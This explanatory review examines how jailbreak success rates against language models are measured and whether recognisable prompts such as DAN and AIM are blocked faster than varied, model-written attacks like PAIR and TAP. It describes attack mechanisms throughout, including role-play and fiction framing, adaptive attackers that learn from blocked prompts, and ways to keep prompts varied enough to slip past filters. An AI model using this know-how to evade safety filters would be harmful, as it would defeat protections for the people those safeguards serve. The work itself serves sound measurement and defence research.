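# Black-Box Jailbreak Success Rates and the Blocking of Recognisable Prompts

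## How jailbreaks are measured and how providers filter prompts

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help that its safeguards are meant to block. Providers, the companies that offer large language models to the public, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and usually add automatic checks. A jailbreak gets past the training, the checks or both.

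Suppose a restaurant chain trains its cooking assistant never to give out the recipe for the house sauce. If a customer asks for the recipe, the assistant refuses. The customer then makes the same request in a different form, asking for a scene from a play in which an old chef teaches the sauce to an apprentice, and the assistant includes the recipe in the dialogue.

That customer could only send prompts and read answers. An attack under these conditions is called a black-box attack. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which compares 19 attacks and 15 defences, a black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights, its gradients (which show how a small change to the input would shift the output) or the scores it gives to each possible next word. The attacker can still compute a prompt on an open model, where all of these are visible, and try it on the closed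 one.

### The attack success rate

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of 17 attacks on nine models, uses this ratio. The word "attempt" is a problem, though, because researchers typically take a list of harmful questions, run the attack on each one for a while, and count the questions that ended in a harmful answer. The ASR is therefore the share of the attacker's goals that the attack met, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this makes the name misleading.

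The ASR can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by prompt or by question. Suppose an attack tries each of 100 questions ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 prompts succeed, spread over 20 questions. The ASR is 5% by prompt and 20% by question. Luo and Han give formulas for both, and for a third version in which a question counts as a success if any of several versions of the attack works on it. Papers also differ on whether the attack must use one fixed wording for every question or may write a new prompt for each, and Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "top-1" used for both.

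### Who judges success

A person or program has to decide whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The simplest method is string matching, in which a program looks for stock phrases of refusal and scores any answer without one as a success. It therefore counts gibberish and unusually worded refusals as jailbreaks, and misses answers that apologise and then comply. For one attack that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, string matching gave an attack success rate of zero on every model, while another judge gave as much as 43% on GPT models.

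Many recent studies use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Chu and colleagues compared string matching and earlier model judges with human labels, found them useful but not ideal, and had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer on three separate aspects instead. Garbled prompts can make the target produce nonsense, which some model judges classify as harmful, and there is evidence that models favour their own text. The choice of judge can also change which target model appears more vulnerable. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the same attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

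Researchers usually check automatic judges against human labels. Human labelling is slow, though, and labellers need a definition of harm, which papers seldom write down.

A judge's errors feed into the ASR in a simple way. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR that the researchers should expect to measure is

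TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge that is right 80% of the time on two equally weak models can still make one look safer than the other. If attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on both (α = 50%), but the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. For strong models, false alarms matter more than misses. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes will report a rate of about 6%, mostly from false alarms.

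### One try and many

An attacker who fails can try again. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. If tries are independent, all of k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is about 87%. A model with this 2% success rate looks safe on a one-try test, but by this calculation most people willing to spend an afternoon making 100 attempts would jailbreak it.

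Researchers have compared one-try and many-try success rates as if they measured the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The new method drew 392 answers to each question and could pick the most promising, while the established method drew only one. With a 1% chance of success on each of 392 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

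Real tries are not independent, however, and the formula often overestimates success, mainly because some questions are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a single try succeeds 2% of the time on average. If every question has a 2% chance on each independent try, about 87% of questions will succeed at least once in a hundred tries. If two questions in a hundred always succeed and the rest never do, the figure will be exactly 2%. The one-try ASR is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Luo and Han's results for GPT-4o are much closer to the second case. When they sent harmful questions with no jailbreak, 7% succeeded within five tries and only 11% within 80. If every question had the same independent chance on each try, at the rate implied by the five-try figure, roughly 69% would have succeeded within 80.

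Sampling settings also change the spread. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 questions from Llama 2 models, under 49 different settings. The one-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is), but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At high temperature, the chance of success on a single try fell slightly for many questions, but for more of them it rose from practically zero to a small chance, which is often enough over 49 tries.

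On a live service, each attempt can also change the next one's odds of success. An attacker can learn from a refusal and write a better prompt, but the provider can respond to the same refusal by restricting the account. Luo and Han cap the number of queries in their tests partly because, in practice, queries cost money and raise the risk of detection.

### The baseline

The baseline is the share of test questions that a model answers without a jailbreak, and an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without it. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, Luo and Han measured a baseline of 98% with an allowance of 80 tries. With the same allowance, four attacks that use a language model to write their prompts had ASRs between 70% and 91%, so all four did worse than no attack. On GPT-4o, the best of the four reached 87% against a baseline of 11%, so that attack clearly helped.

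A high baseline can mean that a model is unsafe, or that the questions are not very harmful. Chu and colleagues report a baseline of 39% for Llama 3, a model they call well aligned. Two people checked each of their 160 questions to confirm that it broke a rule in the usage policies of the large providers. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions released with an earlier version of the study and disagreed with many of those labels. One question in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be acceptable. A test set with many harmless questions inflates every attack's score, because a model would answer those questions without an attack.

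The baseline also needs as many tries as the attack. Chu and colleagues allowed an attack up to 50 changes to a prompt per question, but in the earlier version of their study they collected only one answer to each plain question. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain questions 50 times on Llama 2, at a high temperature, and reached a success rate of 83%. In the earlier version of Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not very meaningful. Still, a score below 60% does not seem to show that an attack works better than repeating the plain question.

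### One prompt's path through a service

Researchers obtained most of these figures by querying a model with few or none of the provider's other safeguards in place. A public service has more of them. Outsiders know these safeguards only in outline because developers vary widely in how much they disclose about them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

An input filter usually checks a prompt first. A filter is any automatic check, separate from the model's own refusals, that can block a prompt or an answer. Many filters are classifiers, which developers train on examples to sort text into allowed and blocked. The input filter can check only the prompt, and perhaps the earlier turns of the conversation, because it has to decide before the reply begins. It has to do this for every prompt from every user, so it has little time for each one. OpenAI has released a filter,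 gpt-oss-safeguard, that reasons through a written policy. OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that this can take a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples can still do better. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), ready-made filters such as Llama Guard 4 are often tied to their own list of harms and may have no category for a new kind of misuse.

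If the prompt gets through the filter, the model itself may refuse. It can use the whole conversation and any standing instructions from the provider, and refusing adds no delay because the refusal is the reply. Changing what the model refuses is slower than fixing a filter, because the provider generally has to retrain the model or alter its instructions, and either can affect its behaviour on unrelated requests.

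An output filter then checks the answer, normally together with the question. It has the most direct evidence of any automatic stage, because the answer contains any harmful help the model gave. The check runs while the user waits, and the provider can either withhold the answer until the check finishes or show it as it is generated and cut it off if the filter flags it.

Providers have more time when they review conversations after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists that flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, so they can connect prompts that looked innocent one by one. But a review that takes hours or days cannot take back an answer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring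 is more a means of detection and escalation than of direct risk reduction, and its value depends on whether a signal leads to timely action.

The provider may take that action against the account. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how providers can grant and revoke access for a whole organisation, a project or a single API key (the credential a customer's software uses to connect to the model). Closing an account stops every prompt from it, including those that no filter would have caught. Its owner may open another, at some cost. OpenAI's interface for developers, for example, has six usage tiers, and customers move up by spending money, from $5 for the first paid tier to $1,000 for the highest.

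Because a service has so many stages, testing the model alone can give a very different result from testing the whole service. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked several variants of OpenAI's model for help in evading biological screening. An early variant with the separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, while every variant with the full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant, also without those classifiers, that refused every request.

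An ASR is also limited to one version of a model on one date, as that repair suggests. OpenAI also changed which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol would refuse, after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, according to the company's statement in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone who had measured an ASR before the change would have had to measure it again.

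### Does a high ASR predict lasting access?

Researchers disagree about how well a high ASR in a paper predicts how long, or for how many uses, a jailbreak will keep working on a live service once the provider begins to respond. Chu and colleagues argue that attacks built from a few existing jailbreak prompts produce prompts so alike that a provider can soon recognise and block them, however high their ASR on the day of the test. They also argue that attacks whose prompts are varied and read like ordinary requests are much harder for a filter to recognise, and so keep more of their success once defences are in place. Another view is that providers should filter for harmful content in the question and the answer rather than for the wording of attacks.

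## The view that recognisable attacks are soon blocked

In 2023, thousands of people joined online groups to share ready-made jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which told the model to play a character that could ignore its rules. A user pasted in the prompt, added a question and often got an answer. But OpenAI's staff could read the same groups, and by November most of these prompts no longer worked on the newest version of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. This is the clearest evidence for the view that an attack with few, similar prompts is of little practical use, however high its ASR.

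### The shared prompts of 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts into 131 families of near-copies. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families came from two accounts on average and circulated for 42 days, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger families. The original DAN family first appeared on 8 January 2023 and last appeared on 11 October, 276 days later. Shen and colleagues suggest it disappeared because companies kept patching their models.

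Time in circulation is only a rough guide to how long a jailbreak lasts once the provider responds, because people may keep sharing a prompt after it stops working or lose interest in one that still works. Shen and colleagues provide a better guide by testing five prompts from each of the eleven main families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average ASR was 69% on the March version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The model answered about 41% of forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak throughout, so by November it was about four times as likely to answer a question without a jailbreak as with one.

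The model apparently reacted to the jailbreak text itself. When Shen and colleagues put the failed prompts in front of a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, the November version still refused. They suspect that OpenAI added a safeguard without announcing it. The safeguard probably did more than check for a list of the most popular texts, because the ASR of 129 prompts from the smaller families also fell, from 64% to 16%. But three of those little-known prompts still had an ASR above 80%, and modest rewording partly restored the ASR of the others.

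OpenAI took at least five months, and perhaps as many as ten, to release a version that stopped most of the shared prompts, which is longer than "soon" suggests. The first DAN prompt in the collection dates from January, and the June version of GPT-3.5 was nearly as easy to jailbreak as the March one.

### How a filter recognises a prompt

The simplest filter keeps a list of known jailbreak texts and blocks any prompt that contains one. Exact matching takes little computation and almost never blocks ordinary users, because they are very unlikely to reproduce a long jailbreak prompt such as DAN by chance. However, small changes to the text defeat it. A provider can catch slightly altered copies by counting the edits needed to turn one text into another. Shen and colleagues used a measure of this kind to sort their prompts into families.

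Templates are easy to match because they are much longer than the questions people add to them. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, the questions averaged 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the prompts built with AIM, another role-play template from 2023, averaged 383. Any two AIM prompts therefore share about 96% of their text, even when the questions differ.

Other attacks add a string that a program has computed and that looks like gibberish to a reader. The strings can differ completely from one another, so a list is of little use, but a perplexity filter can detect them. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it follows from the probability p that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it:

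log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if it gives every token 1 in 10,000. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A short burst of gibberish in a long fluent prompt may not raise the average enough to be blocked, so some versions also compute the perplexity of each stretch of about ten tokens.

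Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the filter against an attack that adds 20 tokens of gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a list of plainly worded harmful questions, so that none of those would trigger the filter. On five open models, at most 1% of the attack's prompts got through. On average, however, the whole-prompt version also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the version that checks short stretches flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues call losing one harmless request in ten untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to other checks instead of dropping them.

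A perplexity filter does not help against DAN, because DAN is written in fluent English. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit of 3,000 records from fluent jailbreaks. Perplexity never exceeded the threshold at any of five settings, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. High perplexity indicates unusual text, which need not be harmful, and a widely copied jailbreak template can have a normal score.

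The provider needs a classifier to detect fluent attacks. A typical classifier converts each prompt into a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions and learns where the attacks lie. If an attack's prompts lie close together and far from ordinary prompts, the provider can identify their region from a few examples and block it with little effect on ordinary users. The two conditions are separate, because an attack's prompts can resemble both each other and ordinary prompts.

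The prompts shared in 2023 met the first condition better than the second. When Shen and colleagues mapped their collection by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter based on meaning alone would block many of those ordinary prompts too. However, the map had only two dimensions, while a classifier can use hundreds, along with set phrases and other details of wording that a map of meanings may lose.

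### A model of one template

A simple model shows why similarity might matter more than the ASR. Suppose a provider has a q = 1% chance of noticing each use of a template, independently, and blocks the template as soon as it notices. On average, the provider blocks the template after 1/q = 100 uses. The probability that the template survives n uses is (1 − q)^n, which is about 50% for 69 uses and 5% for 300. The block applies to everyone, so the template's survival depends on the total number of uses, not on how many people used it.

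If each use succeeds with probability a and is detected with probability q, the template yields about a/q harmful answers before it is blocked. With an ASR of 90% and a 1% chance of detection, that is about 90 answers. Doubling the ASR has the same effect as halving the chance of detection, but the ASR cannot exceed 100%. An attacker with an ASR of 50% can therefore at most double the yield by raising the ASR, while making the template ten times less likely to be detected increases the yield tenfold.

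Now suppose the attacker has 1,000 unrelated prompts, and that finding one doesn't help the provider find the others. Each prompt lasts 100 uses on average, so the attacker will get about 100,000 uses in total before the provider has found them all. If the attacker spreads the first 10,000 uses evenly across the prompts, about 900 of them will still be unknown to the provider afterwards.

A seed-based attack can also produce 1,000 different prompts by altering a few existing jailbreaks, called seeds. But if the prompts come from five seeds, and detecting one version of a seed lets the filter block every other version, the provider needs only five detections, which take about 500 uses. Providers hope to achieve this through rapid response, which retrains filters on a few observed jailbreaks so that they also block similar ones.

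The model's estimate depends heavily on its assumption that the provider acts at once, as the prompts of 2023 show. If 1,000 people a day had each used DAN once, a 1% chance of detection per use would have ended it within about three hours on average. Detection can hardly have been the obstacle, because people were posting the prompts in public under the label "jailbreak". The delay probably came from building and releasing a block. If people use a template r times a day and the provider needs D days to act, the average number of uses rises from 1/q to 1/q + rD. With the same 1% chance of detection, 1,000 uses a day and a 30-day delay, that is 30,100 uses, of which 30,000 occur during the delay.

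A recognisable template can also last a long time if few people use it. Someone who keeps one private and uses it five times a week takes 20 weeks to reach 100 uses. Some Discord users in the study by Shen and colleagues seem to have understood this, and asked others not to post their prompts on public sites. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

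### Seventeen attacks and eight defences

Chu and colleagues tested directly whether filters stop attacks with similar prompts. They used 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, and nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Llama. Of the 17 attacks, three are texts that people shared online, including AIM, and another four are seed-based. Five attacks need access to a model's internals or settings, so the researchers ran them only on the five open models.

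With no added defences, LAA had the highest average ASR, at 87% over the nine models, and reached 100% on DeepSeek-V3. It is a seed-based attack that searches for an ending to add to a fixed template. PAIR and TAP, which use no seed, averaged 64% and 65%. In both, a language model writes a prompt and then rewrites it based on the target's response. DrAttack, which splits up and rewords the question, averaged 63%.

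Chu and colleagues then added eight defences, individually and then together. One was a perplexity filter. Another, OpenAI's moderation filter, changed almost nothing. Three were successive versions of Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to check for harmful content. Another defence deleted parts of the prompt and checked what remained, and another reminded the model to answer responsibly. The last was Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that Meta trained to spot attacks.

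| Attack | Type | No defence | Perplexity | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | shared text | 62% | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| LAA | seed-based | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | seed-based | 58% | 58% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| MasterKey | seed-based | 56% | 56% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| GCG | computed gibberish | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | written by a model | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
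| TAP | written by a model | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | reworded question | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

Prompt-Guard alone cut the success rates of all seven attacks based on shared texts or seeds to 1% or less, but barely affected PAIR, TAP and DrAttack. With all eight defences on, LAA went from the most successful attack in the study to one that never worked, and DrAttack became the most successful. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of seed-based prompts, and advise researchers to give seed-based attacks lower priority.

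An attack that needs no seeds can still be easy to recognise. GCG needs none, and its ASR fell to 2%, mostly because of the perplexity filter. An attack that translates the question into Zulu fell from 30% to 4% for the same reason. The test covered sixteen attacks (the seventeenth changes a model's settings, not the prompt), and only four kept an ASR above 10%. Even those four lost much of their success. PAIR lost three quarters of its ASR and TAP nearly as much. The filters that look for harmful content reduced the success of these two much more than Prompt-Guard, which hardly recognised their prompts.

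### The same attacks over seven months

Chu and colleagues also ran twelve black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. This comes closer to measuring durability, because the attacks were already public and OpenAI could respond to them.

The main change on GPT-3.5 came in mid-February, when OpenAI replaced the model version offered under that name. ASR fell for every attack except PAIR, and the shared texts largely stopped working. This fits the view, but GPTFuzz, which is seed-based, held up about as well as PAIR and TAP, so the new version did not stop every attack that started from a shared text.

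The results on GPT-4 are harder to reconcile with this view. OpenAI kept the same version throughout, and the ASRs hardly changed in seven months, with small declines for one shared text and one attack that encodes the question. OpenAI may not have tried to block these attacks on GPT-4, or its attempts may have had little effect. Either way, attacks that a small classifier could recognise kept working for more than half a year. Even if a provider can block a recognisable attack within a day, it may not do so for months.

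### How much the zeros prove

The plain questions make the 0% ASR for AIM and LAA behind all eight defences harder to interpret. Without any jailbreak or added defence, the models answered 42% of these questions on average. In six of the 16 categories, including political campaigning and failing to disclose the use of AI, they answered between 78% and 94%. Chu and colleagues do not report how many plain questions the models would still answer with all eight defences on. Probably a fair number, because filters such as Llama Guard are designed to catch more serious harm than a campaign leaflet. If so, adding AIM to a question makes an answer less likely, as the shared prompts did on GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

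That strengthens the case against recognisable attacks but weakens the case for varied ones. PAIR's remaining 16% could come largely from mild questions that the models would have answered anyway and that no filter blocked. Testing the plain questions against the same defences would settle this. Without that test, the gap between 0% and 16% shows that Prompt-Guard blocks seed-based prompts and lets many of PAIR's through, but it is weak evidence of how much dangerous help PAIR can still obtain.

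The attacks were also static, meaning that nobody changed them in response to what the filters blocked, as an adaptive attacker would. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that a gibberish attack lost most of its strength when they also optimised it to pass the perplexity filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), by contrast, found that such a filter perfectly separated unadapted attacks from natural prompts but failed against adapted ones. The zeros therefore apply to people who copy a published attack and use it unchanged. Many misusers may well do this, since four fifths of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, which Shen and colleagues took as a sign that most were amateurs.

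Meta may well have trained Prompt-Guard on some of the attacks used to test it. Its training data was a large corpus of attacks, whose contents Chu and colleagues do not list. The three shared texts in their study were the most popular ones on a public jailbreak website, and the seed-based attacks start from similar texts. If some of these were in the training data, that would not undermine the claim that a provider can block an attack it already knows, and the view rests mostly on that claim. But the test would then be little evidence of how well a classifier blocks new templates.

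Finally, Chu and colleagues did not measure false positives, the legitimate requests that a filter blocks, either for single defences or for the combination. They report only the ASR and the share of jailbreak prompts that pass, both of which would be zero for a filter that blocked every prompt. If each of the seven defences that can block prompts wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary requests, independently of the others, together they would block about 7%. The true figure could be lower, because filters often wrongly block the same requests, or much higher, given what Jain and colleagues found for perplexity alone.

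### The pattern in newer tests

Luo and Han's September 2026 comparison includes DAN, AIM and a third shared text called DevMode. With five tries per question, none of the three succeeded on GPT-4o, and the best reached 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Plain questions reached 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think that developers have trained newer models to refuse these fixed characters. All three texts still succeeded on at least 95% of questions on the much older Vicuna, as expected of a model that nobody has patched.

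A model that resisted one shared jailbreak prompt could still be vulnerable to another. On a GPT-3.5 version from January 2024, AIM had a success rate of 2%, DAN 33% and DevMode 64%, compared with 46% for plain questions. Altering the prompts also raised success rates on some models. A version of GPTFuzz that uses a language model to rewrite its seed prompts reached 34% on GPT-4o with 80 tries per question, compared with 11% for plain questions. On Claude Sonnet 4 it reached 1%, below the 9% for plain questions.

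Luo and Han left the shared texts out of their filter tests because those texts already did badly on newer models. Instead, they tested five stronger attacks, starting with Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the classifier that did so well for Chu and colleagues, also did well against two fixed-template attacks, cutting their success rates from above 90% to zero. One of these attacks comes from the same work as LAA. But Prompt Guard 2 failed to stop a third fixed-template attack, SeqBreak, which hides the question in a longer series of tasks. The GPT-3.5 results show SeqBreak next to ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite each question.

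| Defences on GPT-3.5 | SeqBreak (fixed templates) | ReNeLLM (model-written) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 59% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, on the prompt | 21% | 50% |
| Three filters on the question and answer | 51% | 2% |
| All five filters and a reminder to the model | 6% | 7% |

Filters on the prompt did better against the fixed templates than against the model-written prompts, as the view predicts. Filters that also read the answer did far better against the model-written prompts, whose variety gave little protection at that stage. With all the filters on, the two attacks had about the same success rate.

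The order reversed when Luo and Han put the same full set of defences around a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and used a different list of 200 questions. The success rate of ReNeLLM, which writes its prompts afresh, fell from 92% to zero, while that of SeqBreak, which uses three fixed templates, fell from 99.5% to 16.5%. On GPT-5.4 mini both fell to zero, although SeqBreak's rate was only 7.5% without the defences. The full set also wrongly blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, while both models without it blocked none.

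SeqBreak does not refute this view, because the filters in the test were ready-made and nobody retrained them on the attack. A provider that noticed SeqBreak could add its three templates to a blocklist the same day. The result does show that a fixed template is no easier to block than any other prompt until someone notices it or a classifier happens to generalise to it. The filter tests by Luo and Han and by Chu and colleagues measured how well existing filters already covered each attack, not what happens after a provider responds.

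Luo and Han also chose their five attacks by ASR on undefended models, so they may have missed attacks that do only moderately well on those models but pass filters well. They left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks had ASRs near zero in pilot runs. By 2026 researchers had published all of these attacks, with or without seeds, and developers could train against any of them. Low variety may make an attack quicker to block, but varied attacks also seem to become much less effective once their method is public.

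## The view that varied attacks outlast filters

Providers build filters largely from prompts they have already seen, and an attacker needs only one prompt that gets through. If a language model writes a new prompt for every request, and the prompts share nothing that a filter could use, each new block stops only a prompt that nobody would have reused, however quickly the provider acts. The provider also cannot simply block more broadly, because that would reject legitimate requests from ordinary users.

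Writing a new jailbreak used to take a person some time and skill, but a language model can do it in seconds. In attacks such as PAIR and TAP, one model writes the prompts and another scores the target's answers. The first model uses each answer and its score to improve the next prompt. Its output is partly random, so two runs with the same goal produce different prompts. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Prompt-Guard hardly affected either attack.

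An automated attacker can also learn from the filter, using each blocked prompt as a hint about what to avoid. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they tested.

Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that variety can also raise the success rate. One possible reason is that different versions of an attack work on different questions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring this by union coverage, the share of questions on which at least one version succeeds. If three versions each succeed on 30 of 100 questions, union coverage is 30% if those questions are all the same and 90% if none overlap. Part of any gain comes from the extra tries alone.

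This view assumes that attackers can keep finding successful prompts that differ from each other. Whether they can do so depends on how one measures the difference.

### Measuring variety

The most common measure uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The distance between two prompts is one minus this similarity, and the variety of an attack is the average distance over all pairs of its prompts. For n prompts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, that is

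variety = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where the sum counts each pair once.

Three prompts make three pairs. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the variety is 0.13. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the variety is 0.70.

*OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against published attacks, applies this measure to the prompts that succeeded against GPT-5.2. PAIR scored 0.79 for variety, the seed-based GPTFuzz 0.53, and several attacks with fixed templates less than 0.2. Variety predicted success poorly. One of the more varied attacks succeeded on 11% of questions, while an attack that scored only 0.17 succeeded on 97.5%.

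Another measure is the number of attempts an attacker needs to get n distinct successes. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses a similarity cut-off of 0.75 to decide whether two successful prompts are distinct. By that standard, the first three prompts in the example above count as one attack and the other three as three separate attacks.

The average number of attempts needed to get a given number of distinct successes reflects both an attack's success rate and its variety. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80% of attempts, with its successes spread evenly over only five kinds, and another succeeds on 20% of attempts, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds. The first attack gets five distinct successes in about 14 attempts on average, compared with 25 for the second. But the second gets 20 distinct successes in about 101 attempts, which the first can never do. If the provider blocks each kind as it notices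 it, the second attack will last longer despite its lower ASR.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Developers often train a model to attack their own systems to find weaknesses before others do. Testing a system by attacking it is called red teaming. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model writes prompts, gets a reward for each success and becomes more likely to write similar prompts.

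A simple calculation shows why this tends to reduce variety. In one common version, the model writes 16 prompts for a question, and each prompt gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The weight of prompt i in the next update is

(rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If only one of the 16 prompts succeeds, its weight is nearly 4, while each failure has a weight of about −0.25. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the prompt that worked. The weight is the same even if the attacker has used the idea a hundred times before, and the formula does not reward new ideas.

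Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three training runs, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the target. Over 24 updates, the success rate of the attacker's first prompt on 26 test questions rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%, while the average distance between prompts for the same question fell from about 0.23 to 0.14. Prompts that framed the request as a story or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three rounds of training and 63% in the last three. The attacker's prompts also became longer, which by itself tends to reduce the measured distance. Among prompts of similar length, the measured loss of variety was about 30%, down from almost 40%.

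In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested whether the attacker lost variety because the target learned to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few that worked. An attacker trained against a target that never changed lost half its variety within 12 rounds, while one facing a target that Tava kept retraining lost only 11%. By round 24, both had lost nearly half. Tava thinks the loss probably comes from the reward, which depends only on success. But the experiment had one run per condition and never changed the reward, so it does not settle the cause.

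By the last rounds, at least 80% of the prompts in both conditions began with the same four words. A provider that noticed this could block most of them with a simple rule. But prompts with other openings succeeded about half the time, compared with about 60% for the common opening, so an attacker who had to give up that opening would probably succeed only slightly less often.

### Rewarding novelty

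Several papers from 2024 already addressed this problem. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* added a reward for novelty, which shrinks as the attacker repeats itself. *DiveR-CT* relaxed the requirement to maximise the harm score, to give the attacker more room to explore. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had the attacker write a series of prompts for each goal and rewarded it for making each one different from those before. They compared how several attackers performed against GPT-4 Turbo.

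| Attacker | Variety | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Trained with the curiosity reward | 0.08 | 69% |
| Rewarded for differing from its earlier prompts | 0.15 | 86% |
| Rewarded for differing from them in style | 0.14 | 79% |

The attacker trained only for success wrote nearly the same prompt every time. Adding a reward for difference restored more than half of the lost variety but lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. That rate counts any answer that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged as unsafe, whether or not it met the attacker's goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only answers that met the goal, the last two attackers succeeded just 3% of the time. This matters little to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it matters more to a misuser, who usually wants a particular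 answer.

Later work found that a reward for variety can help but is hard to use reliably. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), such a reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training but raised it on other kinds. The reward made training fail with some settings, including those that had worked best without it.

### Different words, same mechanism

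An attacker can also earn a reward for variety without finding anything new. Beutel and colleagues noticed that adding arbitrary text easily raised the score, so they penalised long prompts. They also judged that the prompts from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although their measured variety seemed high.

Prompts to the restaurant's cooking assistant can work in the same way even when their wording differs. One customer asks for the scene with the old chef and the apprentice, another for a letter from a dying grandmother to her niece, and a third for the transcript of an imaginary trial over a stolen recipe. The prompts have few words in common, and their embeddings may be far apart because they mention different people and places. But all three customers are asking for the recipe inside a piece of fiction. A filter that compares wording has to learn each prompt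 separately, while one that recognises requests for recipes in fiction could block all three.

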